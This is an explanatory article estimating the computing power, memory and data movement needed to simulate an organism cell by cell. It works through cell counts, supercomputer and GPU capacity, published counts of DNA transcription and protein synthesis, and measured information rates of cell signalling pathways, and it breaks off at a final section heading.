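# Estimating the computing power needed to simulate a whole organism cell by cell

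## What is being estimated, and the units used

A cell-by-cell simulation of an organism is a computer model that represents each of the organism's cells separately. Biologists, physicists and computer scientists have used very different methods to estimate how much information one living cell handles per second, or how much computing it takes to imitate one cell. Some of them have multiplied the result up to a brain, a body or all life on Earth. Multiplying the bytes or operations per second for one cell by the number of cells is meant to estimate what it would take to simulate the whole animal.

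An estimate must distinguish what a cell does in a second from the computation needed to simulate that second. If a cell breaks down a billion sugar molecules in a second, a program that stores only the sugar concentration can simulate this by updating one number a few times. A program that tracks each molecule must make at least a billion updates, and one that tracks each atom must make far more. The computation needed to simulate the same cell activity therefore varies by a factor of a billion or more, depending on the level of detail the modeller chooses.

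### The general formula

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication by a computer. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. A simulation runs in real time when one second of simulated life takes one second of computing. To run in real time, a computer needs

> FLOP/s = sum over cell types of (number of cells × biological events per cell per second × FLOP per event)

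An event here is whatever the modeller chooses to represent, such as a chemical reaction, a channel opening in the cell's membrane or an electrical spike in a neuron. A slower computer can still run the model, but not in real time. If the formula gives 10^18 FLOP/s and the computer runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, simulating one second of the organism's life takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

Many simulations advance by a fixed time step, the interval of simulated time between two updates, and recompute everything at each step instead of going from event to event. The number of events per simulated second is then the number of variables multiplied by the number of steps per simulated second. The program updates each variable 1,000 times per simulated second if the step is a millisecond, and 10^15 times if it is a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). The step has to be shorter than the fastest process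 in the model, or the calculation becomes inaccurate or breaks down, so one fast process can force the program to update all the slow ones just as often.

Two companion formulas cover memory and the movement of data:

> bytes of memory = sum over cell types of (number of cells × bytes of state per cell)
>
> bytes moved per second = sum over cell types of (number of cells × bytes of state per cell × updates per second)

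The state of a cell is the set of numbers that the program must carry over from one step to the next. Running the model ten times slower cuts the FLOP/s and the data movement tenfold, but the memory stays the same because the machine must still hold the state of every cell. The formula for data movement assumes that each update touches the whole state once, so the figure doubles if the update both reads the state and writes it back. Data movement can limit speed more than arithmetic does, since processors often wait for data from memory. Messages between cells add to these requirements, but the formulas include them only if the modeller counts them among the events and the state.

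### Three meanings of "information throughput"

Published figures for the information a cell handles per second differ partly because their authors count different things.

In the engineering sense, information is what gets through a noisy channel. A cell might detect a hormone and respond by switching on a gene. If chemical noise limits the response to distinguishing "hormone present" from "hormone absent", the pathway passes one bit. If the response reliably distinguishes four levels of hormone, the pathway passes two bits, and in general it passes log2 n bits for n levels. The channel capacity is the largest number of bits the pathway can pass from input to output. This is an amount per signal, so converting it to a rate per second requires assuming how often the cell can take a new reading. A one-bit pathway that needs 1,000 seconds to respond carries 0.001 bits per second.

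Other authors count physical or chemical events and call each one an operation. An enzyme that copies DNA chooses one of four chemical letters at each position, which an author may count as one operation or as log2 4 = 2 bits. An enzyme that adds 1,000 letters a second therefore performs 1,000 operations or handles 2,000 bits per second. One can also divide the energy a cell uses by the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit. This gives the maximum number of bits the cell could erase, without listing individual events.

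The simulation compute is the number of operations a computer performs to imitate the cell. For the DNA-copying enzyme, it might be one operation per letter in a program that only tracks the sequence, or an astronomical number in a program that moves every atom of the enzyme and the surrounding water. The "FLOP per event" in the general formula converts an event count into simulation compute, and its value depends on the model used. There is no standard rate for converting bits per second into FLOP/s. The hormone pathway above can simultaneously carry a thousandth of a bit per second, involve thousands of reactions per second, and require billions of FLOP/s to simulate.

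### Two meanings of cellular resolution

Modellers use the term "cellular resolution" for two kinds of simulation, both of which represent every cell separately. In one, each cell is a simple unit with a position, a size, a type, and perhaps a voltage or the levels of a few chemicals. In the other, the program also models the genes, proteins and reactions inside each cell.

The memory needed to represent one cell depends heavily on the level of detail. A cell modelled as a simple unit with 25 numbers of four bytes each takes 100 bytes. A human cell has around 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a program that tracks the amount of RNA and the amount of protein for each gene, in each of 1,000 small compartments of the cell, stores about 40 million numbers, or 160 million bytes. That is roughly 1.6 million times as much, although both modellers would describe the cell as "represented individually",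 and the larger model still leaves out the position of every molecule within its compartment.

Emulation is a stricter goal than either. An emulation reproduces the behaviour of one particular brain or organism, not just behaviour typical of its type, so it requires measurements of that individual as well as computing power.

### How many cells

Estimates usually multiply the computing power needed per cell by a cell count, such as that of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* or the human brain. The adult hermaphrodite worm, about a millimetre long, has 959 somatic cells (all those outside the germ line, which makes eggs and sperm), including 302 neurons. Strictly, these are counts of nuclei, because some of the worm's cells fuse. The human brain has about 8.6 × 10^10 neurons and about as many glia, its supporting cells.

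*The human cell count and size distribution* (Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) combines published data on some 400 cell types in 60 tissues. It estimates about 3.6 × 10^13 cells, or 36 trillion, in a reference man of 70 kilograms, 28 trillion in a woman of 60 kilograms, and 17 trillion in a ten-year-old child. *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells* gets a similar result, between 10^13 and 10^14, by a much cruder method. It divides a body mass of 100 kilograms by a typical cell mass of 10^-12 to 10^-11 kilograms.

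The total cell count is more certain than the counts for individual cell types. Hatton and colleagues note that counts for a single cell type commonly differ two- to fourfold between studies, and sometimes as much as twentyfold. Their count of lymphocytes and other nucleated blood cells is several times higher than some earlier ones.

For a simulation, the mix of cell types in the 36 trillion matters more than the error in the count. About 29 trillion are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus and so no genes to switch on or off. Only about 7 trillion cells have a nucleus. The brain's neurons make up roughly 0.2% of all the cells in the body. Skeletal muscle fibres are fewer than 0.002% of the nucleated cells, yet they account for about half of the body's 45 kilograms of cell mass, and the largest of them has more than a million times the mass of a red blood cell. The general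 formula sums over cell types because an estimate that multiplied a single "typical cell" by 36 trillion would mostly reflect blood cells.

### What computers can do now

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations, using 64-bit numbers (about 16 decimal digits). The November 2026 edition ranks LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, first at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s (TOP500, 2026). This test overstates how fast a computer performs many other tasks. LineShine reaches about 80% of its theoretical peak on it, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On a second test, which uses sparse equations like those in many physical simulations, it reaches 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 1% of its speed on the first test but still the best result on that ranking.

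A single chip is a more convenient unit for small models. GPUs, processors that do thousands of calculations at once, do most of the computing in AI data centres, and Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the future of AI, gives the H100's marketed performance as about 15,800 on an index that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Dividing by 8 gives about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

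An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, which is enough for much AI work but too coarse for most physics. Doubling the length of the numbers usually halves a chip's peak speed, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. By that rule an H100 would do at most 2.5 × 10^14 operations per second at 64 bits. AI chips often do worse, because their designers give up 64-bit speed to make room for circuits that process shorter numbers. FLOP/s figures for AI chips and supercomputers are therefore not interchangeable.

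Newer chips are faster, but the gain is negligible when estimates differ by many powers of ten. The most powerful chip compared in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, scores 60,000 on the same index, a little under four times the H100's score. It has 288 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 8 terabytes per second.

The best-documented total for the world's computing power covers only AI chips, leaving out phones, personal computers and ordinary servers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. At 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second each, 20 million H100s could perform 4 × 10^22 operations per second.

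That figure is already out of date. The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added per quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend held through 2026, the year would add about 33 million, for a total of about 53 million, or 10^23 operations per second. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cites an Epoch AI count in which the largest sites hold the equivalent of 12 million H100s, 27% of the world's deployed AI computing in July 2026. That implies a similar world total, about 44 million, though the 12 million includes sites still under construction. Given the uncertainty in the sales data, 10^23 is accurate to within a factor of about two. At 64-bit precision, 10^22 would be a generous upper limit.

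### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and round. Let every cell have a million events per second, at 100 FLOP each. Let its state take up a million bytes, and let the time step be a millisecond, so that the program goes through the state 1,000 times per simulated second. One cell then needs 10^8 FLOP/s, a megabyte of memory and a gigabyte of data movement per second. Multiplying by the cell counts gives the cost of running in real time:

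| System | Cells | FLOP/s | Bytes of memory | Bytes moved per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, somatic cells | 959 | 9.6 × 10^10 | 9.6 × 10^8 | 9.6 × 10^11 |
| Human brain, neurons only | 8.6 × 10^10 | 8.6 × 10^18 | 8.6 × 10^16 | 8.6 × 10^19 |
| Human body | 3.6 × 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 3.6 × 10^19 | 3.6 × 10^22 |

This imaginary worm fits on one GPU. Its arithmetic would use less than 1% of an H100's capacity, and its memory traffic would use about an eighth of the newer chip's 8 terabytes per second. Simulating the brain's neurons in real time would require about four times LineShine's headline speed. LineShine would therefore take about four seconds to simulate one second of brain time if the program ran as efficiently as the ranking test, or six and a half minutes at the machine's speed on sparse equations. Simulating the body would require about 1,600 LineShines for the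 arithmetic, and the body's state would fill the memory of 125 million chips with 288 gigabytes each.

The last row assumes that a platelet has as many events per second as a liver cell. If the 29 trillion cells without a nucleus instead have only 10,000 events per second each, simulating them takes 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The 7 trillion nucleated cells take 7 × 10^20, so the total drops to 7.3 × 10^20, a fifth of the figure in the table. The number of FLOP per event can vary far more. If a more detailed model uses a million FLOP per event instead of 100, every entry in the FLOP/s column becomes 10,000 times larger, even though the cells are doing the same things.

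## Counting gene copying, protein building and cell assembly as operations

A cell copies stretches of DNA into RNA and reads the RNA to join amino acids into proteins. Both processes build a chain one unit at a time from a fixed set of units, so they resemble digital computing more closely than most of what a cell does. Some researchers have therefore counted each unit added as one operation. Others have counted the bits needed to describe a finished cell and divided by the time the cell takes to build itself.

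### Copying DNA into RNA

*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) treats all life on Earth as one parallel computer. DNA is its storage, and its speed is the rate at which cells copy DNA into RNA, a process called transcription. The paper measures this speed in nucleotide operations. In each operation, the enzyme RNA polymerase adds one chemical letter (a nucleotide, or base) to a growing strand of RNA.

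The storage estimate multiplies cell numbers by genome sizes. Bacteria and other cells without a nucleus number about 5 × 10^30 and have 3.2 million base pairs each, for a total of 1.6 × 10^37 base pairs. Dividing global plant biomass (about 1.2 × 10^18 grams, the average of four estimates) by 2 × 10^-10 grams per cell gives 6 × 10^27 plant cells. At 6 billion base pairs each, they hold 3.6 × 10^37. Everything else adds about 2%, bringing the total to 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, or 5.3 × 10^31 megabases, give or take two-thirds. The plant figure is probably too high, because much of the biomass is wood, and most wood cells are dead and have lost their DNA. But cruder calculations from the DNA in soil and water, and from the world's organic carbon, give between 1 and 6 × 10^37, so the order of magnitude looks sound.

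For the speed, they use measurements of RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies most genes in animals, plants and fungi. It moves along DNA at 18 to 42 bases per second, and they take 30:

> 5.3 × 10^37 bases × 30 per second = 1.6 × 10^39 nucleotide operations per second

They round this to 10^39 and call it the biosphere's potential computing power, about 10^22 times that of Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer of the time. In the abstract they claim only that the speed exceeds 10^24.

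Multiplying the number of bases in the genome by 30 bases per second overestimates the operations, because 30 bases per second is the speed of one enzyme. The calculation would require an enzyme at every base, copying it 30 times a second, but the enzymes could not fit that closely because each covers about 35 bases. A gene of 1,000 bases with one enzyme on it produces 30 operations per second, not the 30,000 given by the formula.

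Landenmark and colleagues say that their figure assumes all DNA is transcribed at once, and that the true share is unknown and could be orders of magnitude smaller. As a guide, they mention that growing *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, transcribes about 25% of its genes. Multiplying by 25% would not fix the error, because the calculation would still assume one enzyme for every base in the active genes. It requires the number of enzymes at work, which cannot be derived from the amount of DNA.

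An energy check shows how large the error is. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) assumes that each operation takes about 10^-19 joules. Performing 10^39 operations per second would then take 10^20 watts, roughly a thousand times the sunlight that the Earth's surface absorbs and a million times the estimated power use of all life.

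They then estimate an upper limit from the power use of microbes in places where energy is scarce. A microbe with an enzyme on every base would need about 10^-11 watts, but these microbes use only 10^-20 to 10^-18 watts. That allows at most one active enzyme per 10 million to one billion bases. With 3.2 million bases per genome, the average cell would have at most 0.003 to 0.3 active enzymes, so most such cells are copying nothing at any moment. Applying this limit to all DNA gives at most 10^30 to 10^32 operations per second. This is rough, because plants hold two-thirds of the DNA in the original estimate and the limit comes from energy-starved microbes. Even so, it lowers the total by at least seven powers of ten.

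### The same count for a human cell and body

For human cells, biologists have counted the active enzymes directly. The database entry BioNumbers' *Number of nascent RNA chains per HeLa cell* gives about 90,000 for HeLa cells, a line of human cancer cells that laboratories have grown since the 1950s. About 15,000 of these enzymes make RNA for ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, and 75,000 make everything else. At 30 bases per second each,

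> 90,000 enzymes × 30 bases per second = 2.7 × 10^6 nucleotide operations per second

Based on the range of measured speeds, the cell produces between 1.6 and 3.8 million bases of RNA per second. At 2 bits per base, it produces about 5 million bits of RNA per second.

Assuming one enzyme per base would overestimate the number of operations by a factor of 70,000, because the cell has one active enzyme per 70,000 bases. A human cell has about 6.2 × 10^9 base pairs, counting both sets of chromosomes, so the formula would then give 1.9 × 10^11 operations per second.

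If all of the body's 7 trillion nucleated cells were as active as HeLa cells, they would perform 1.9 × 10^19 nucleotide operations per second. The true rate is probably lower, because HeLa cells divide quickly and most cells in an adult do not. With one enzyme per base, the rate for one person would be 1.3 × 10^24, which is more than the 10^24 that Landenmark and colleagues give in their abstract as the minimum for the whole biosphere.

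Their storage figure is also a poor guide to the memory a simulation would need. They count every copy of a genome as separate information, even in clones, because each organism interacts with its surroundings differently. That may be reasonable for an ecosystem, but a program simulating a body could store the genome once, in about 1.5 gigabytes, and add a short list of differences for each cell, rather than store 7 trillion nearly identical copies.

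### Adding amino acids to proteins

Landenmark and colleagues suggested a further project to count the amino acids that cells add to proteins. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) did this in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* and gave a reason for calling the process computation. They consider a biological process to be computation if it is reliable and repeatable, especially if it can be modeled as a digital operation. Translation, the building of a protein from an RNA template, fits this criterion well. A ribosome reads the RNA three bases at a time and adds the matching amino acid, one of 20 kinds, to the chain. The same RNA almost always yields the same protein.

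They next ask how little energy any physical device could use for this task. Their starting point is a general form of the Landauer limit, in which the least work equals kT (Boltzmann's constant times the temperature) multiplied by the drop in entropy. Before translation, the amino acids float in a pool that contains all 20 kinds in equal numbers. A chain of 325, the average length of a protein, could have any of 20^325 sequences, so the entropy is ln(20^325), or 325 × ln 20. Afterwards there is only one sequence, and the entropy is zero. The least energy for the whole protein is therefore 325 × kT ln 20, or 4.03 × 10^-18 joules, and dividing by 325 gives the cost of one step:

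> kT ln 20 = 1.24 × 10^-20 joules per amino acid

A real cell uses ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for most of its work. It uses two ATP to attach the amino acid to a carrier molecule and the equivalent of two more to join it to the chain. Four ATP release 3.17 × 10^-19 joules, about 26 times the minimum. Kempes and colleagues estimated that the best supercomputers of the time used about 10^8 times the minimum for a bit operation, although a supercomputer can run any program, while a ribosome can only add amino acids.

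The factor of 26 depends on which steps count as part of the computation. If attaching the amino acid to its carrier counts as preparation, the energy used falls to two ATP and the factor to 13. Including the energy for producing the RNA template adds three to six ATP per amino acid and roughly doubles the original factor. Kempes and colleagues say that neither choice is wrong, because each suits a different question. They also leave out the energy needed to gather amino acids from three-dimensional space into a line, which would raise the theoretical minimum.

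### How many amino acids per second

The paper calculates a whole cell's rate of protein building by multiplying the number of ribosomes by the top speed of one ribosome, 63 bases per second, and dividing by three. It labels the 63 as amino acids per second in one place, but only bases fit the formula, and bacterial ribosomes add at most about 20 amino acids per second. The paper's yeast cell has 187,000 ribosomes, which at 21 amino acids per second each would add 3.9 million amino acids per second in total.

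Their other data for yeast can be used to check that result. The cell contains about 50 million proteins and doubles in 7,562 seconds. At 325 amino acids per protein, it has to add about 2.1 million amino acids per second just to duplicate itself. The ribosomes therefore work at a little over half of their supposed top speed on average, or somewhat more if we include the replacement of damaged proteins.

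For a mammalian cell, Kempes and colleagues use 12.7 million ribosomes, a count from rat liver, and the formula gives 2.7 × 10^8 amino acids per second. The check that worked for yeast fails here because they enter only 170,000 proteins for the mammalian cell. That is fewer than the cell's ribosomes and far fewer than the proteins they enter for the much smaller yeast cell. The 170,000 figure is probably the typical count for one kind of protein.

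Measurements on whole people avoid the problem. Physiologists who trace labelled amino acids through the body find that an adult makes roughly 300 grams of protein a day, mostly to replace protein that has broken down. An amino acid in a protein weighs about 110 daltons on average, so 300 grams contain 1.6 × 10^24 of them. Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives

> 1.9 × 10^19 amino acids per second for the body, or 2.7 × 10^6 per nucleated cell

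The body total matches the transcription figure above by coincidence, since that figure assumes 7 trillion cells transcribing as fast as HeLa cells. At 4.3 bits per amino acid (log2 20), the average cell makes protein at about 12 million bits per second.

The measured rate is a hundredth of what the ribosome formula gives for a liver cell. Liver cells are larger and more active than average, and mammalian ribosomes are slower than bacterial ones. If all 7 trillion nucleated cells built protein at the formula's rate, that alone would take about 590 watts, while a resting adult uses roughly 100 watts in total. At the measured rate, protein building takes 6 watts.

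Growth also makes a large difference. *E. coli* holds about 3 million proteins and can double in 2,400 seconds. To do so, a cell of 10^-12 grams must add about 400,000 amino acids per second to its proteins. Per gram of cell, that is about a thousand times the human rate, so scaling a growing bacterium up to the mass of a person would overestimate the person's rate by the same factor.

The totals that Kempes and colleagues calculate for the biosphere depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. If every bacterium grows at its maximum rate, they plot totals on a scale from 10^36 to 10^40 amino acids per second, depending on average cell size. At four ATP per amino acid, even 10^36 would take 3 × 10^17 watts, more than the sunlight the Earth's surface absorbs. They point out that most of the world's living matter hardly grows at all. When they use the slowest-growing bacteria as the model, their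 total drops to 1.9 × 10^30 amino acids per second.

### Specifying a whole bacterium

Another approach is to estimate how many bits it takes to describe the finished cell, rather than counting steps. According to the website Information Philosopher, contributors to a conference organised by the physician Henry Quastler made the first such estimates for a bacterium and published them in 1953. An early calculation by the biophysicist Morowitz gives 4.6 × 10^10 bits for a typical bacterial cell.

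Zhirnov and Cavin (2013), in *Future Microsystems for Information Processing*, turned this kind of number into a processing speed. They worked at an American semiconductor research consortium and wanted to know how a cell compares with the smallest possible electronics. They concluded that *E. coli*, at about one cubic micrometre, far outperforms any silicon system that could fit in the same volume. Their textbook *Microsystems for Bioelectronics* (2026), now in its third edition, treats the cell as a machine whose task is to assemble a copy of itself. The copy takes about 10^11 bits to specify and 2,400 seconds to build:

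> 10^11 bits ÷ 2,400 seconds = 4 × 10^7 bits per second

The 10^11 is the low end of a range that comes from two methods. One is to list the atoms. Without its water, *E. coli* has about 3 × 10^10 atoms of roughly ten elements. Naming an atom's element takes log2 10 = 3.3 bits, and Zhirnov and Cavin allow 32 bits for each of its three position coordinates. That is about 99 bits per atom and 3 × 10^12 bits for the cell, which they consider an upper bound. The bound is generous because 32 bits divide a micrometre into steps smaller than a proton. Coordinates accurate to a tenth of a nanometre, about the size of an atom, need only 13 or 14 bits each, which reduces the total to about 1.3 × 10^12 bits.

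The other method starts from the heat that growing bacteria give off. Researchers converted the heat into bits, on the theory that a cell uses most of its energy to put molecules in their correct places, and obtained 10^11 to 10^13 bits. Zhirnov and Cavin chose the bottom of that range to be conservative, but 10^11 is closer to a maximum, because it is about what a cell could process if it used all its energy for information processing with perfect efficiency. *E. coli* consumes about 1.4 × 10^-13 watts, or 3.4 × 10^-10 joules in 2,400 seconds, and dividing by the Landauer limit gives 1.1 × 10^11 bits.

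The figure of 10^11 bits is also far more than the cell needs as instructions. The genome of *E. coli* has 4.6 million base pairs, or 9.2 million bits, about a ten-thousandth of that figure. A newborn cell inherits working machinery as well as a genome, but chemistry supplies most of the remaining detail. Once a ribosome has joined the amino acids in the right order, the chain usually folds by itself, without further instructions for placing its atoms. Much of the other detail does not matter, because two healthy *E. coli* cells have their molecules in completely different positions. Counting only the sequences of the cell's proteins gives about 4 × 10^9 bits, or 1.8 million per second, about 4% of Zhirnov and Cavin's rate.

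Dividing by the time to build a cell also makes the result useless for most of the human body. The same bacterium might take ten hours to divide in poorer food, which would reduce its calculated processing speed 15-fold although its description had hardly changed. A neuron that never divides would have a speed of zero. Multiplying 4 × 10^7 bits per second by 36 trillion cells gives 1.5 × 10^21 bits per second, which is the rate for a body made of dividing bacteria.

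| What the estimate counts | Operations per cell per second | Bits per cell per second | Operations per second, human body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases copied, one enzyme per base | 2 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^11 | 10^24 |
| Bases copied, 90,000 enzymes (HeLa) | 3 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^6 | at most about 2 × 10^19 |
| Amino acids added, liver ribosomes at top bacterial speed | 3 × 10^8 | 10^9 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Amino acids added, measured protein synthesis | 3 × 10^6 | 10^7 | 2 × 10^19 |
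| Bits to specify *E. coli*, divided by building time | not applicable | 4 × 10^7 | not applicable |

### What the counts leave out, and what they cost to simulate

Kempes and colleagues say they count only a fraction of a cell's computation, and that they chose translation because it is simple and well defined. They list other computations in the cell, including metabolism, the control of what the cell takes in, and the way bacteria steer towards food. They say it is difficult to count the bit operations for even a single chemical in a metabolic network. A full count for an animal would also include signals between cells and thought in the brain.

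A count of strings often omits the main thing a cell does. A mature red blood cell builds no proteins and scores zero, although it carries oxygen and keeps its chemistry in balance for about four months. A neuron that fires a hundred times a second gets the same score as a silent one if both make protein at the same rate. Muscle contraction counts only through the proteins that the muscle later has to replace.

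The counts also don't give the FLOP/s needed for a simulation, even one limited to protein building. A model that tracks only how much of each protein a cell contains can store 20,000 numbers and update each one every second. At 10 FLOP per update, this takes 2 × 10^5 FLOP/s, or less than a tenth of a FLOP for each amino acid the average cell adds. Simulating the atoms takes far more. Adding one amino acid takes a twentieth of a second even at bacterial speed, which is 5 × 10^13 steps of a femtosecond, and a ribosome has more than 100,000 atoms. At one FLOP per atom per step, simulating that one addition would take more than 5 × 10^18 FLOP.

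## How many bits a cell's signalling pathways carry

A cell copies genes and builds proteins using information it already has, but it also takes in information from outside through signalling pathways. These are chains of proteins that usually start at a receptor on the cell's surface and often end at its genes. Measurements of these pathways give much smaller numbers than the counts of bases and amino acids. A single reading of a signal typically carries one to three bits, and a rapid series of signals carries around ten bits per hour.

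### Measuring information through noise

A pathway that only distinguishes "hormone present" from "hormone absent" passes a full bit if the hormone is present half the time and the cell never makes a mistake. The uncertainty about the hormone, or entropy, is then one bit, and the cell's response removes all of it. The general measure is mutual information:

> mutual information = entropy of the signal − entropy that remains once the response is known

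The entropy is the sum of −p log2 p over the possible signals, where p is the probability of each. If the cell gives the wrong response 10% of the time, 0.47 bits of entropy remain, and the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. The mutual information also depends on how often the signal occurs. If the hormone is present only 1% of the time, even a cell that always responds correctly gains an average of 0.08 bits per reading, because the hormone is nearly always absent. The channel capacity is the mutual information for whichever mix of signals makes it highest, so it describes the pathway and not the cell's surroundings.

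*Limits on information transduction through amplitude and frequency regulation of transcription factor activity* points out that one bit does not guarantee an error-free choice between two levels. For example, a response that narrows four equally likely concentrations down to two carries one bit without identifying the exact concentration.

### About one bit per reading

Cheong, Rhee and colleagues (2011), in *Information Transduction Capacity of Noisy Biochemical Signaling Networks*, exposed mouse cells to different concentrations of TNF, a protein that signals inflammation. After 30 minutes they measured how much NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes, had moved into each cell's nucleus. Across thousands of cells, the responses to different concentrations overlapped so much that the channel capacity was only 0.92 bits. That is enough to distinguish about 1.9 concentrations (2^0.92), so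 a cell's response indicated whether TNF was present but little about how much. Several other pathways also carried about one bit. The highest capacity they found was 1.61 bits, for a pathway in fruit fly embryos.

Adding a second pathway added very little information. TNF also activates the protein ATF-2, which carried 0.85 bits. If the noise in the two pathways were independent, the pair would have carried 1.27 bits, but Cheong and colleagues measured 1.05. Both pathways start at the same receptors, so noise there affects both. Cheong and colleagues calculated that the receptors pass about 1.26 bits at most, however many pathways follow. *Modeling heterogeneous signaling dynamics of macrophages reveals principles of information transmission in stimulus responses* (2025), which models immune cells, also attributes most of the noise to the receptors.

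Combining cells increased the information more. The average response of 14 neighbouring cells carried up to 1.8 bits, far less than the roughly 13 bits obtained by multiplying the single-cell figure of 0.92 by 14. Cells exposed to the same hormone receive largely the same message, so multiplying the bits per cell by the number of cells in a body would count that message again for every cell.

### Reading the response over time, one cell at a time

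*Accurate information transmission through dynamic biochemical signaling networks* (Selimkhanov, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) tracked NF-κB, calcium or ERK, a protein that helps control growth and movement, in 910,121 living cells. The response at any single moment carried less than one bit, but the whole time course carried around 1.5 bits. The time course carries more because it helps separate differences between cells from differences in the signal. At one moment, a sensitive cell's response to a weak signal can look the same as a sluggish cell's response to a strong one, but the two responses rise and fall differently.

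Estimating information from whole time courses is difficult. A 2019 study put the capacity of the NF-κB time course at 1.3 bits. *ALICE* (2026) presents a new estimation method that gives 1.05 bits for the whole time course but 1.34 bits for just the first nine images of the cells. Extra images cannot remove information, so at least one of the method's two figures must be wrong, and errors of a few tenths of a bit seem likely in this kind of work.

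A larger problem is that most of these experiments pool the responses of many cells, so lasting differences between cells look like noise. Kramar, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Single cells can resolve graded stimuli*, avoided this by testing the same cells repeatedly. They gave human breast cells a receptor that responds to blue light, flashed seven strengths of light at half-hour intervals, and repeated the cycle 15 or 20 times. The ERK response of an individual cell carried 1.5 bits on average and 2.2 at best, out of a possible 2.8 (log2 7). When they pooled the cells, the figure fell to 0.5 bits. The average may be somewhat high, because they kept only the 60 cells that gave a clean signal for more than three days.

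Yeast gives a similar result. Andrews and Brent (2025), in *Individual yeast cells signal at different levels but each with good precision*, reanalysed images of cells responding to a mating pheromone. A randomly chosen cell's response carried 1.35 bits, but they calculated that an individual cell can transmit more than 3 bits, enough to distinguish eight concentrations. Stable differences between cells caused 91% of the variation, measurement error 8%, and noise inside the cells only about 1%. However, each cell was exposed to only one concentration, so they had to estimate the 3 bits by combining the steadiness of single cells' responses with the population's average response.

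### Bits per hour

These figures are amounts per reading, not rates. Grabowski, Czyż and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to the rate of information transmission through the MAPK pathway*, used a computer model to show that the information transmitted grows almost in proportion to time if the signal arrives in pulses. The model predicted a rate of less than 2 bits per hour for the MAPK/ERK pathway, the chain of proteins that activates ERK.

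The measured rate was several times higher. In *The MAPK/ERK channel capacity exceeds 6 bit/hour*, Nałęcz-Jawecki, Gagliardi and colleagues (2023) exposed human breast cells to sequences of light flashes, each lasting a tenth of a second, and recorded ERK activity every minute. They then tried to infer the timing of the flashes from each cell's response. More frequent flashes can carry more information per hour, but a cell needs time to recover after each one. The researchers detected about 70% of flashes that came ten minutes after the previous one, and nearly 90% of those that came after fifteen minutes.

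Encoding information as a flash or no flash at regular times gave at best 4.1 bits per hour. Encoding it in random intervals between flashes gave 5.6, and random intervals with a minimum gap of 15 to 20 minutes gave 6.6. A second method of calculation, which skips reconstructing the flashes, gave 8.5 bits per hour. All these figures exclude the 20% of cells that responded most weakly. The pathway therefore carries roughly 0.002 bits per second. The average nucleated cell in the body builds protein at about 12 million bits per second, six billion times as fast.

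*Quantifying cancer- and drug-induced changes in Shannon information capacity of RTK signaling* (Nałęcz-Jawecki, Roth and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same group, reports a capacity of 7.2 bits per hour for the ERK pathway in another human cell line. About a third of these cells hardly responded. In the rest, the capacity was about 11 bits per hour for ERK and 15 for a faster pathway that works through calcium. With both pathways open it was 13, less than for the calcium pathway alone, because the two push the same reporter protein in opposite directions and their signals partly cancel. Other proteins in the cell might keep the two signals separate, but the result shows that adding the capacities of separate pathways can overestimate the total.

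Some bacterial pathways are faster. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) engineered the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* so that light controlled its production of cAMP, a small messenger molecule, and found that cAMP could carry about 40 bits per hour. Jin (2025), in *Bacterial second messengers achieve extraordinary signal capacity*, notes that the team has not determined how much of this information the bacterium's other proteins use.

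### A whole person at 10 bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) applies the same theory to human behaviour. It counts the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that do not matter for the task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English text is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Someone preparing to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded has to memorise one of 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or 65 bits. A record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second. Other tasks range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

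The senses take in far more information. One cone cell, a colour receptor in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister estimate that the information rate of sensory input is about 10^8 times that of behaviour, and they consider this ratio unexplained.

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| ERK pathway in a human cell line | 0.002 |
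| cAMP in an engineered bacterium | 0.01 |
| One neuron in the cerebral cortex | about 10 |
| Behaviour of a whole person | about 10 |
| One cone cell | 270 |
| Optic nerve | at most 10^8 |
| All the cones in one eye | 1.6 × 10^9 |

The figure for behaviour covers only deliberate tasks. In a 2025 news item from Case Western Reserve University, the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls it "airtight" for conscious tasks but says unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. A simulation of a body would also have to include much of what Zheng and Meister set aside as noise, such as the force of each keystroke.

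### Why a low bit rate does not make simulation cheap

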